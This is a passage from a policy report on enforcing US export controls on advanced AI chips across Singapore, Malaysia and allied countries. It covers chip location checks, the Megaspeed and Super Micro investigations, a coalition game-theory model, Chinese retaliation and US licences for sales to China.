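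A foreign government may not want Washington or Nvidia to have an up-to-date record of where its AI chips are, especially if its own ministries use some of them. It could run the landmark itself and report only whether each chip had passed. Some experts also fear that buyers will switch to chips without tracking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement*. That risk seems modest while Nvidia's best processors have no close substitute, but it would grow if Chinese chips caught up.

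Location alone cannot show how somebody is using a chip, as the Atlantic Council acknowledges. This is the largest limitation of location checks, and it has no technical fix. For example, a processor in Johor that its owner rents to a Chinese company would pass every location check.

Cost, at least, is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. Even the top figure is about a tenth of what BIS's enforcement unit received in 2026.

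### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and congressional negotiators have since put it into the annual defence bill, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the bill also contains the MATCH Act, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. Both chambers still had to vote, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's prospects are good.

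The version of the act that the committee approved in March is looser than the tracking mandate people often describe. It would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company, or location signals as the options. Commerce could therefore comply with little more than paperwork. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The criticism is fair, though that wording would not stop Commerce from choosing surprise visits.

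The industry has sent mixed signals about whether tracking is practical. The American chipmakers' association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm his account.

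### What Nvidia announced

On 30 November 2026, seventeen days after that report, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI processors. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and produces results that customers can show to BIS in an audit. Nvidia also said its staff would continue to visit customers' sites. It is creating a chief compliance officer post that will report to both the chief executive and the board.

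Nvidia can make this a condition of sale, so it doesn't have to wait for Malaysia or Singapore to pass a law. The requirement addresses a real weakness, front companies that pose as cloud providers. But the tool covered only slightly more than 100,000 processors when Nvidia made the announcement, less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already taken to China. In its statement, Nvidia did not extend the requirement to ordinary companies that buy servers for themselves, or to the resellers who supply shell companies. It also did not say what would happen to a customer whose chips stopped reporting.

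### What a coalition could add

Nvidia can run its own landmarks in member countries, but a host government may trust the results more if it runs some of them. Each chip should respond to landmarks run by at least two members, so that no single government or company could confirm its location alone. The landmarks should also regularly time signals to one another, because the distances between them are known and a false reading would stand out. Members should worry if one landmark's timings keep disagreeing with its neighbours', or if landmarks have received no response from a rising share of chips.

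Manufacturers know which chips they sold to whom, but they lose track of them after a resale. A shared register would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved site, and owners would have to update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. A customs officer in Kuala Lumpur could then look up a server at the airport and see that it was supposed to be in a Johor data centre. This would help with chips in transit, which location checks miss, and would give Malaysia the import records it lacks. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate. Companies would also worry about revealing their stock to competitors, though it would be enough for officers to look up one serial number at a time.

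The clearest signs that the register is failing would be seized chips that are missing from it, or the same serial number in two places. Records that show too few changes are another sign. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so one that reports no changes is probably not updating its records.

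**Customs data exchange.** Researchers found the gap in Malaysian server trade in yearly totals, long after any smuggled chips had gone. If customs services compared records shipment by shipment, and those records included serial or model numbers, they could ask about missing servers within days. The exchange would not cover the last leg of most routes, because China is unlikely to share its records. The exchange would be failing if members' figures matched only because members had copied the same false declaration, if replies took months, or if traders switched to vaguer descriptions of shipments that nobody compared.

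**Mutual inspections.** Malaysian officers can enter a Malaysian data centre under Malaysian law, and they far outnumber the BIS officers in the region. Members could agree on a common checklist and inspect sites at one another's request. But a government that has spent years trying to attract a data centre may not want to find anything wrong there. Another member should therefore choose, at short notice, which sites and serial numbers to check, and send an observer to some of the visits. If almost every site passes while chips from those sites keep turning up in China, the inspections are not working.

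## Investigating and prosecuting across borders

By the time an inspector finds empty racks, the chips have usually left the country, and the people who moved them may have left too. To punish anyone, prosecutors have to prove who bought the servers, what the buyer told the supplier and where the servers went. The supplier's emails may be in California, the export declaration in Singapore, the warehouse log in Malaysia and the payment records in Hong Kong, so no police force can collect all four on its own authority.

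### From a tip to a charge

A cross-border case can have six steps, although investigators often skip some of them.

1. Somebody reports a suspicious sale, or officials notice one. An anonymous tip started Singapore's server investigations, while American officials say that their own monitoring led them to Megaspeed.
2. Investigators ask the seller for its orders, payment records and serial numbers.
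3. Officers visit the buyer, often with local police or customs officers if they come from another country.
4. Customs officers seize the goods if they are still in the country. If they have gone, police can still go after the proceeds, which in Singapore's fraud case included a luxury house.
5. Prosecutors charge a person or company with breaking their own country's law.
6. If the suspect is abroad, prosecutors can ask for extradition. If they cannot reach a suspect or have too little proof, officials can blacklist the company instead.

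### Asking another country for evidence

Direct contact between police forces is the quickest channel. An officer in Singapore can call the FBI's attaché at the American embassy and ask whether the FBI recognizes a name. Getting an answer depends on goodwill, and the answer is usually a lead rather than evidence the officer can use in court.

Customs agreements let two customs services exchange shipping records and compare declarations. The United States has them with more than 80 partners, including Singapore. They suit diversion cases because a false destination on a form is a customs matter. However, they often restrict the receiving side from using the records for other purposes.

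Mutual legal assistance is the formal channel through which one state asks another to use its compulsory powers, such as a search warrant or an order to a bank, and to send the results in a form that a court will accept. A prosecutor drafts the request, a central office in each country checks it, and a local judge may have to approve the search. The United States and Malaysia have had a mutual legal assistance treaty since 2009, and Singapore and Malaysia both belong to a 2004 South-East Asian treaty. A 2000 agreement between the United States and Singapore covers only drug trafficking, but Singapore's law also allows assistance to a country that promises the same in return.

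A government can often refuse another country's request for help if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. Sending an H100 chip to Shenzhen without a licence breaches American law but usually not Singapore's. An American request is more likely to succeed if it concerns fraud, because lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime almost everywhere.

| Channel | What it can produce | How long it takes |
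|---|---|---|
| Police contact | Leads, names, voluntary interviews | Days if both sides are willing, but no good data |
| Customs agreement | Declarations and shipping records | No good data |
| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence for use in court | About 10 months on average for requests to the United States; 6 to 24 months in a European survey |
| Extradition | The suspect | Sometimes years if the suspect contests it |

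The ten-month average comes from a review group that President Obama appointed in 2013, and the range of 6 to 24 months comes from a Council of Europe committee in 2014. Both focused mainly on electronic records such as emails, so the figures are only a rough guide to chip cases. A smuggler can set up a company within three weeks of a new rule, so even ten months is a long time.

Extradition can take years. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that her alleged conduct would not have been a crime in Canada, which had no comparable sanctions on Iran. The judge rejected this in 2020 because the alleged offence was fraud, which is also a crime in Canada. The same reasoning could help in chip cases where a buyer lied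 to the supplier, since that lie might also count as fraud. But Meng was still fighting extradition in September 2021, when American prosecutors made a deal with her and she went home. China had held two Canadians for almost all of that time. A government in South-East Asia would have to consider the risk of similar detentions before arresting a well-connected Chinese executive.

### Two investigations of Megaspeed

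Megaspeed reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and investigators in two countries have tried to find out whether some went on to China. The company says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

Governments seldom discuss open investigations in detail. Singapore and the United States did so here because Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about personal ties to Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account that day. The American Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement four days later, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. The table compares the two accounts and lists the main public events since.

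| Date | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Police and customs start investigating Megaspeed and other companies | – |
| May 2025 | – | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | – | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| 24 June 2025 | Police interview Alice Huang and take her passport | BIS inspects Megaspeed and interviews her; Justice later takes over the criminal investigation |
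| 7 July 2025 | Police and prosecutors ask for help with Super Micro, which supplied servers | – |
| From September 2025 | Police repeat the request to the Justice Department and the FBI | – |
| February 2026 | Police find insufficient evidence against Alice Huang, who leaves on 26 February | – |
| March 2026 | – | Prosecutors announce charges against Super Micro's co-founder and two others |
| 12 November 2026 | Ministry says that the United States has given little help | – |
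| 16 November 2026 | – | Commerce and Justice publish their account |
| 23 November 2026 | – | Commerce adds Megaspeed to the Entity List |
| 24 November 2026 | Prime minister describes a planned enforcement mechanism with the United States | – |
| 8 December 2026 | – | News outlets report an indictment of a Chinese executive who allegedly worked with Megaspeed |

The two governments describe the visit of 24 June 2025 differently. The American departments called it an enforcement action and wrote that BIS agents carried out the check "in conjunction with" Singaporean officials, based on Commerce's own investigation. The Singaporean ministry called it a voluntary check by BIS and said that the police interviewed Alice Huang the same day as part of their separate investigation. Both descriptions could be accurate, since officers can visit the same office for different reasons.

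Singapore also says that it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed on the day of the visit. If so, both countries had been investigating the company for about four months without Singapore knowing about the American investigation. The United States did know that Singapore was looking into server exports more generally, because Singapore had said publicly in March 2025 that it was asking for American help with that inquiry.

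The more serious disagreement is over Super Micro's records, which Singapore's police wanted to compare with what the companies had declared. By November 2026 the police had been asking American officials for help with the supplier for 16 months and had received little. In their statement, Commerce and Justice described the June check as a joint effort and praised their own record against smugglers, but did not address this complaint.

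A Singaporean minister discussed the Megaspeed case with the US deputy secretary of state in Washington, and both sides promised to keep talking (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). When Garekar asked US agencies about the case soon afterwards, the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its press release on the Super Micro arrests.

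### Who could have held Alice Huang

Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months without enough evidence to charge her. The United States may have had better evidence, but its officers could not detain her in Singapore. The US government could have asked Singapore to arrest her for extradition under a 1931 treaty still in force between the two countries, but neither government mentioned such a request in its account.

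In February 2026 the police decided they could not charge her over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, for playing down her role in the company when they questioned her. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said there had been no basis for prosecuting her further.

American help might not have changed this result. Super Micro's records could show what a buyer had told the company and which serial numbers it received, but not necessarily where a server went after it reached Malaysia or whether Alice Huang knew. The police needed evidence of that from Malaysia and from wherever the servers ended up. If the servers went to China, the police were unlikely to get evidence from there, since China's government has little reason to help enforce American controls.

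Singapore may also have had other ways to get the records. The ministry described a meeting and repeated requests, but not a formal request for legal assistance, which could have led an American judge to order Super Micro to produce documents. A foreign investigator can also apply directly to an American court under section 1782, a statute that covers criminal investigations before anyone has been charged, although the judge may refuse. Singapore's police could have demanded any sales records held at Super Micro's office there. It is unclear whether Singapore tried any of these, so Washington may not be responsible for the whole delay.

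### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three people, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. The three allegedly sent about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia H200 and B200 processors to China through a front company in South-East Asia. At the average price in this case of about $31,000 per chip, that would be some 80,000 processors. As of mid-November 2026, prosecutors had not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

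The United States may have stayed silent partly because pressing Super Micro to help Singapore could have warned suspects at the company, if American prosecutors were already investigating them in July 2025. American law also forbids prosecutors to disclose what they learn through a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. A judge can let them share such material with a foreign prosecutor, but only if they request it.

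This is only a guess, because Washington has given no reason. After Liaw's arrest there was no more risk of warning him, yet Singapore still reported little help eight months later. Prosecutors may have had other secret work to protect. In December 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed another indictment, of Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* and Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) report that Shao allegedly conspired to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. The indictment ties Megaspeed to the $2.5 billion scheme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed*.

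If the allegation is right, Singapore's police were asking about the right supplier from the start, while American investigators withheld the evidence, perhaps for a defensible reason. Singapore, the transit country, let a suspect go. Coalition planners usually worry that transit countries will not cooperate, but in this case the exporting country did not share what it knew.

The Justice Department may also have trouble bringing Shao to trial. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so if Shao stays in China, the charges will mainly restrict where he can travel. Liaw, by contrast, helped found a company based in California, where American investigators could reach people and records. The American departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. That figure covers people charged and does not show how many of them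 have been convicted or can be brought to court.

### Blacklisting without proof of diversion

Commerce could put Megaspeed on the Entity List without waiting for a trial. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 November that Commerce had done so, and the listing also covers six related companies. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the stated ground, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, so Commerce did not have to find that any of them had diverted a chip.

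A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to list. A listing covers everything subject to American export regulations, including ordinary office computers in many cases. The committee can rely on intelligence that prosecutors could not use in court, so listing is very useful when investigators have good information but no admissible evidence.

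The listing still came late, between 23 and 35 months after Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. Nvidia had acted 17 months before the listing, within about a month of receiving the request for records. Secrecy does not convincingly explain the whole delay, since Megaspeed knew from the day of the visit that BIS was interested. Officials may have thought that Nvidia's refusal to sell was enough, but it did not bind resellers. An earlier listing would have made it illegal for any of them to supply Megaspeed without a licence.

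Blacklisting also does little to help a partner country prosecute. Singapore's police could not use the listing to prove a false declaration in court, because the American committee based its decision on risk and did not have to publish its evidence.

### Singapore's fraud case over servers sent to Malaysia

In its wider server investigation, Singapore also charged three men in February 2025 with misleading suppliers about who would use the servers they bought. Gao and Hawkins (2025) reported in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro, went from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. He had asked the Malaysian and American governments for information.

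Singapore's case over Nvidia-linked servers has grown slowly. Prosecutors charged the chief financial officer of Aperia, a local technology company, in April 2026. By July they had brought further fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and charged four companies, according to *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026). *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that one of the four, a Chinese national called Li Ming, faces charges of fraud and fraudulent trading.

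In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers. Two companies that Shi helped to run allegedly bought them from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Both companies were also charged, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies.

*Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) reports that the purchases were made between May 2024 and February 2025 and were worth more than $100 million. That is at least $109,000 per server. Eight H100s alone would cost about $200,000, so either the true total is much higher or many of the servers held fewer or cheaper chips.

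Prosecutors allege that Aperia obtained the servers by lying to its suppliers, which would make the servers the proceeds of a crime. Acquiring them would then be an offence for any buyer who had reasonable grounds to believe they were criminal proceeds, so the case does not rely on an export offence. Each of Shi's 41 charges carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both. Much of the evidence is presumably in contracts and bank records in Singapore, so locating the servers matters less here than in the Megaspeed investigation.

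It does depend on the original fraud. American prosecutors allege that Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, took part in a diversion scheme. If defendants in Singapore could show that people at their supplier already knew who the real users were, they might argue that they had not acted dishonestly towards the company. Nobody has publicly connected Aperia's servers to that alleged scheme, but the possibility gives Singapore's police another reason to want Super Micro's records.

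Finding out who used the servers would not show whether anyone broke export law. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Li Ming allegedly helped build a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers. If those customers rented servers that stayed in Malaysia, the arrangement may have been lawful under American rules until November 2026, although any lie to the supplier could still have been fraud.

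### Malaysia asks for the importers' names

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia asked the United States to name the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

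Malaysia is partly responsible for the gap, since it requires no permit to import these chips. But the United States has threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, and it can hardly expect Malaysian officers to inspect customers they cannot identify.

American officials may not have a complete list of buyers in Malaysia either. BIS will see the names of future buyers in licence applications, but many past shipments went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia without a licence or an American export declaration. Nvidia and the server makers know their direct customers, and distributors know some of the companies that bought from them. A useful list would have to combine information from all these sources, and it would still miss servers that changed hands inside Malaysia.

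Confidentiality is also an obstacle. American law protects the information in licence applications and end-use checks, though the Commerce Secretary can release it in the national interest. Companies will also object to giving a foreign government their customer lists. BIS could begin with the names of buyers it already suspects and the serial numbers of the products they bought. Malaysia needs this information most urgently, and it concerns few honest companies.

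Malaysia's customs service could now search past import declarations under the heading for computers to find machines worth more than, say, $50,000 each. That would exclude nearly every laptop and leave a manageable list of importers to question. The search would miss smugglers who declared a low value, but those posing as ordinary data centres had less reason to lie when importing the machines than when re-exporting them.

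Malaysian investigators are also checking whether Megaspeed's local affiliate re-exported its servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted processors. An audit would be good evidence if an outsider matched the serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records. Malaysia's officers can enter the data centres, but they would need Nvidia or the American government to supply those records.

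### How to stop cases stalling

The planned mechanism between Singapore and the United States could fix some of this. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) describes it as a way to facilitate the enforcement of American chip controls, and CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026) says its purpose is to help the American authorities. Singapore's complaint, however, was about American help for its own investigation. If the mechanism only sent Singaporean records to Washington, the next investigation in Singapore would face the same problem as the Megaspeed one.

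Each government should therefore have a named office that must answer the other's requests by a deadline, perhaps 30 days for sales and shipping records. An office that cannot share something should have to say so, even if it cannot give the reason. Singapore's prosecutors could then decide whether to wait, apply to an American court or drop the case. Both governments could also publish how many requests they received and how long it took to answer them, without naming any suspect.

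They also need to find out earlier when they are investigating the same company. Without opening their files to each other, each could submit the names of companies under investigation to a small group of cleared officers, who would tell both sides only when a name appeared on both lists. In the Megaspeed case, such a check could have found the overlap in February 2025. Names could leak, so investigators would probably want to hold back the most sensitive ones.

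Some cases justify a joint investigation team, which European countries use often. The governments sign an agreement on a particular case, and their investigators can exchange evidence directly instead of sending a separate legal request for each item. Malaysia worked in one with the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine to investigate the shooting down of flight MH17 in 2014. A team on server smuggling could let each country investigate its own offence: fraud in Singapore, false customs declarations in Malaysia and unlicensed exports in the United States.

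None of this replaces a formal request. In early November 2026, about two years after Commerce had opened its own case, Malaysia's trade minister gave the lack of a request as a reason for not investigating Megaspeed's affiliate. Commerce may have had good reasons to keep quiet at first. But after BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025, asking Malaysia to check where the servers were would have told the company little it did not already know, and some of the servers might still have been there.

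## Keeping governments in the coalition

Governments often hold back from enforcement even when they have enough legal power and evidence, partly because the enforcing country bears most of the burden and gets only part of the benefit.

### A small payoff example

Suppose a coalition has four members, and each decides every year whether to enforce the controls. A member that enforces them loses 10 units through reduced trade, spending on customs staff and trouble with Beijing. Its enforcement also gives every member, itself included, a security benefit of 4 units. The group therefore gains 16 units, more than the 10 lost, but the enforcing member gains only 4.

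| Other members enforcing | Payoff from enforcing | Payoff from looking away |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |

Each member is 6 units better off if it doesn't enforce, whatever the others do. If all four members reason this way, nobody enforces and each gets nothing, although each would have gotten 6 units if they had all enforced.

The numbers change if smugglers can move easily between hubs, because strict enforcement by three members then achieves almost nothing until the fourth joins. Suppose each member gains 16 units if all four enforce and nothing otherwise. A member that drops out saves 10 units but loses 16, so full enforcement can last as long as all members trust each other to continue, but a member that suspects another has stopped enforcing has no reason to go on.

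Real members also differ in how much they gain. Malaysia may see no security benefit in keeping chips out of China. If so, it loses 10 units by enforcing in either version of the example.

### What changes the result

Governments deal with one another year after year, so they can punish cheating later. Suppose all four members enforce until they discover a cheat, then stop for good. In the first version of the example, a cheat that the others discover after a year gets 12 units once and then nothing, while an honest member gets 6 every year. If a unit next year is worth a fraction d of a unit today, honesty pays when

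6 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 12, which means d ≥ 0.5.

Most governments are patient enough for that, but slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If discovery takes k years, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5, so d must be at least 0.71 if discovery takes two years and 0.79 if it takes three. Commerce took roughly two years to blacklist Megaspeed after opening its investigation.

Doubts about the policy's future have a similar effect. A government might normally value next year's unit at 0.9 but see a 30 percent chance each year that Washington will abandon the controls. Its d is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is high enough to deter it from cheating if the others would discover it within a year, but not if they would take two years.

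Stopping all enforcement to punish a member that cheats also hurts the honest members. Excluding only the cheat from a benefit is more precise. If members get easier chip licences worth 20 units a year, a member that saves 6 units by cheating gains on average only if it has a better than 70 percent chance of keeping those licences.

Members can also pay a reluctant country to enforce. In the first version, the other three gain 12 units from its enforcement, so they could give it 11 and still gain 1. That would cover the full cost of enforcement even for a country that gets no security benefit from it. They would have to pay for things they can observe, such as completed inspections, because nobody can count the smuggling that a customs service has prevented. However, offering payment gives a country that would have enforced anyway a reason to hold out for money.

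### Lost tenants and lost sales

For South-East Asian governments, the largest commercial risk is losing Chinese data-centre customers. Figures on that income are scarce, but if half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, and operators charge an assumed $100 per kilowatt a month, those customers pay roughly $840 million a year. Malaysia keeps only part of this, through taxes, wages and electricity sales, because foreign investors own some of the largest operators.

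Fulcrum warns that governments risk losing Chinese capital for digital infrastructure if they lean too far towards American compliance, and American technology if they lean too far the other way. It recommends that the region coordinate its export controls so that outside powers cannot play countries off against each other. Coordination would ease the fear that tenants will move from Johor to Batam, but it would not replace tenants who left the region altogether.

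Japan and the Netherlands have more to lose from restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. ASML made about 36 percent of its sales in China in 2024, and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker, made roughly two-fifths of its sales there in the year to March 2025. When Washington persuaded Japan to restrict equipment exports in 2023, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers, as Park recounts.

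The losses from export controls were smaller than feared, at least at first. ASML's annual sales to China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024, even though the Dutch government restricted more of its machines over that period. Chinese factories were buying the older models that remained legal, partly to stockpile them. This is reassuring for a government considering narrow controls, but it also suggests that those controls left a lot of useful equipment on sale. Wider controls, such as those the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt, would reduce these sales.

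Park argues that Washington should acknowledge the uneven costs to its allies and offset them. One way would be to steer subsidised American chip factories towards buying from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Compensating a few equipment makers is easier than compensating hundreds of data-centre landlords, builders and power suppliers in Malaysia.

### How China can retaliate

China can withhold materials that other countries need. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars and missiles. In October it announced controls on five more and extended its rules to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year, then extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China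 extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licensing rules remain in force.

Licensing lets Beijing put pressure on one country by slowing down its applications, without announcing a ban. If Japan tightened its chip controls, a Japanese carmaker could run short of magnets, and it would be hard to prove the connection.

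China can also make it illegal to obey foreign rules. It adopted blocking rules in January 2021 and first used them on 2 May 2026, when the commerce ministry told everyone in China to disregard American sanctions on five oil refineries. The order covers the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and Chinese parties can sue a business that harms them by complying with the sanctions, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, replied that anyone who followed the Chinese order would risk secondary sanctions. A foreign bank with a branch in Shanghai may therefore have to risk penalties from either China or the United States.

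Two Chinese regulations from April 2026 go further and also target foreign export controls, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). One lets officials block what they consider improper foreign jurisdiction, and within weeks they used it to forbid cooperation with an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a maker of cargo scanners. The other restricts information-gathering about supply chains inside China, which could cause trouble for a server maker that asks a Shenzhen company who really owns its Malaysian customer.

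Companies have already faced retaliation or lawsuits in several disputes:

- The energy company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks in early 2026 for about $40 million, because the banks had blocked a payment under American sanctions. Both cases are pending, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).
- China put seven European defence and aerospace companies on its unreliable entity list in April 2026, after the EU had included Chinese firms in a sanctions package.
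- In June 2026 it listed ten American entities and barred anyone, in any country, from passing them Chinese dual-use goods, as Hsiao (2026), in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*, reports.

The Dutch dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, is the most worrying example for an allied government. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister took powers over the company. Four days later China banned exports of some components that Nexperia made in Chinese factories, which threatened supplies to European carmakers. The minister suspended his order in November, citing progress in talks with Beijing. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, has since sued Nexperia in China for about $1.2 billion. Although the dispute was about control of a company rather than the diversion of chips, it showed how quickly Beijing could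 put an ally's industry at risk.

China has, however, used such powers sparingly. Debevoise and Morrison Foerster both describe a focus on a small number of serious disputes, and China did not punish a transit country for inspecting cargo in any of the cases above. After BIS announced the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China extended a pause in its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. China may be less restrained towards Malaysia, though, because Malaysia has far less to retaliate with than the United States does.

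A transit country can write its rules to reduce its exposure to pressure from China. Debevoise distinguishes between China's objections to discrimination and its objections to foreign investigators collecting information on its territory. A Malaysian permit that applies to every destination and is enforced with records held in Malaysia gives Beijing less reason for either complaint. Coalition members could also promise in advance to share stocks of scarce materials with any member that China singles out.

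### American licences for the same trade

Partners have reason to ask why they should stop chips that Washington is willing to license for China. On 19 November 2026, the day the November rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of chip licences for China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and Commerce approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

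The 272,000 chips in the headline of Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) are the total for four buyers: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after Commerce had approved their chips.

The total is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of processors that smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in all their applications. But the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fake and suspected them of being fronts for smugglers. BIS had just named Singapore as a diversion risk.

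Alibaba's position was especially odd. A few days after its approval for 75,000 chips became public, Commerce blacklisted the company's Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, over the risk of diversion, in the same action that blacklisted Megaspeed (Telecompaper, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*).

American officials and companies answer that Commerce, after consulting other agencies, approved only about a quarter of the chips that applicants wanted, and that Nvidia's better Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remain barred. Far fewer chips shipped than the approvals allowed. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200s and related chips in China, equivalent to about 90,000 H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each. The company says it has since stopped shipping them.

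A licensed sale also differs legally from smuggling because it names the buyer and lets BIS set conditions, whereas a smuggled chip can go to anyone. A country can sell some weapons to a foreign army and, without contradicting itself, prosecute people who smuggle them to it. This argument is legally sound, but it may not persuade a Malaysian minister, who would be risking Chinese investment to stop a re-export to a company that the United States supplies directly.

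The bigger worry for partners is that Washington might trade the controls away. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over foreign chip sales. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said in July that President Trump had made export controls "a bargaining chip" and that Commerce had not blacklisted a Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*).

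Congress may limit that discretion. Mast's bill to require licences for certain chips passed his committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), and the annual defence bill now includes the AI Overwatch Act. A law would reassure partners more than another rule, because the administration could not drop it during trade talks. Until a law passes, Washington could ask partners to focus on chips that it refuses to license for anyone in China, starting with Blackwell. It could also warn them before it changes its sales policy.

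### The dispute at the United Nations

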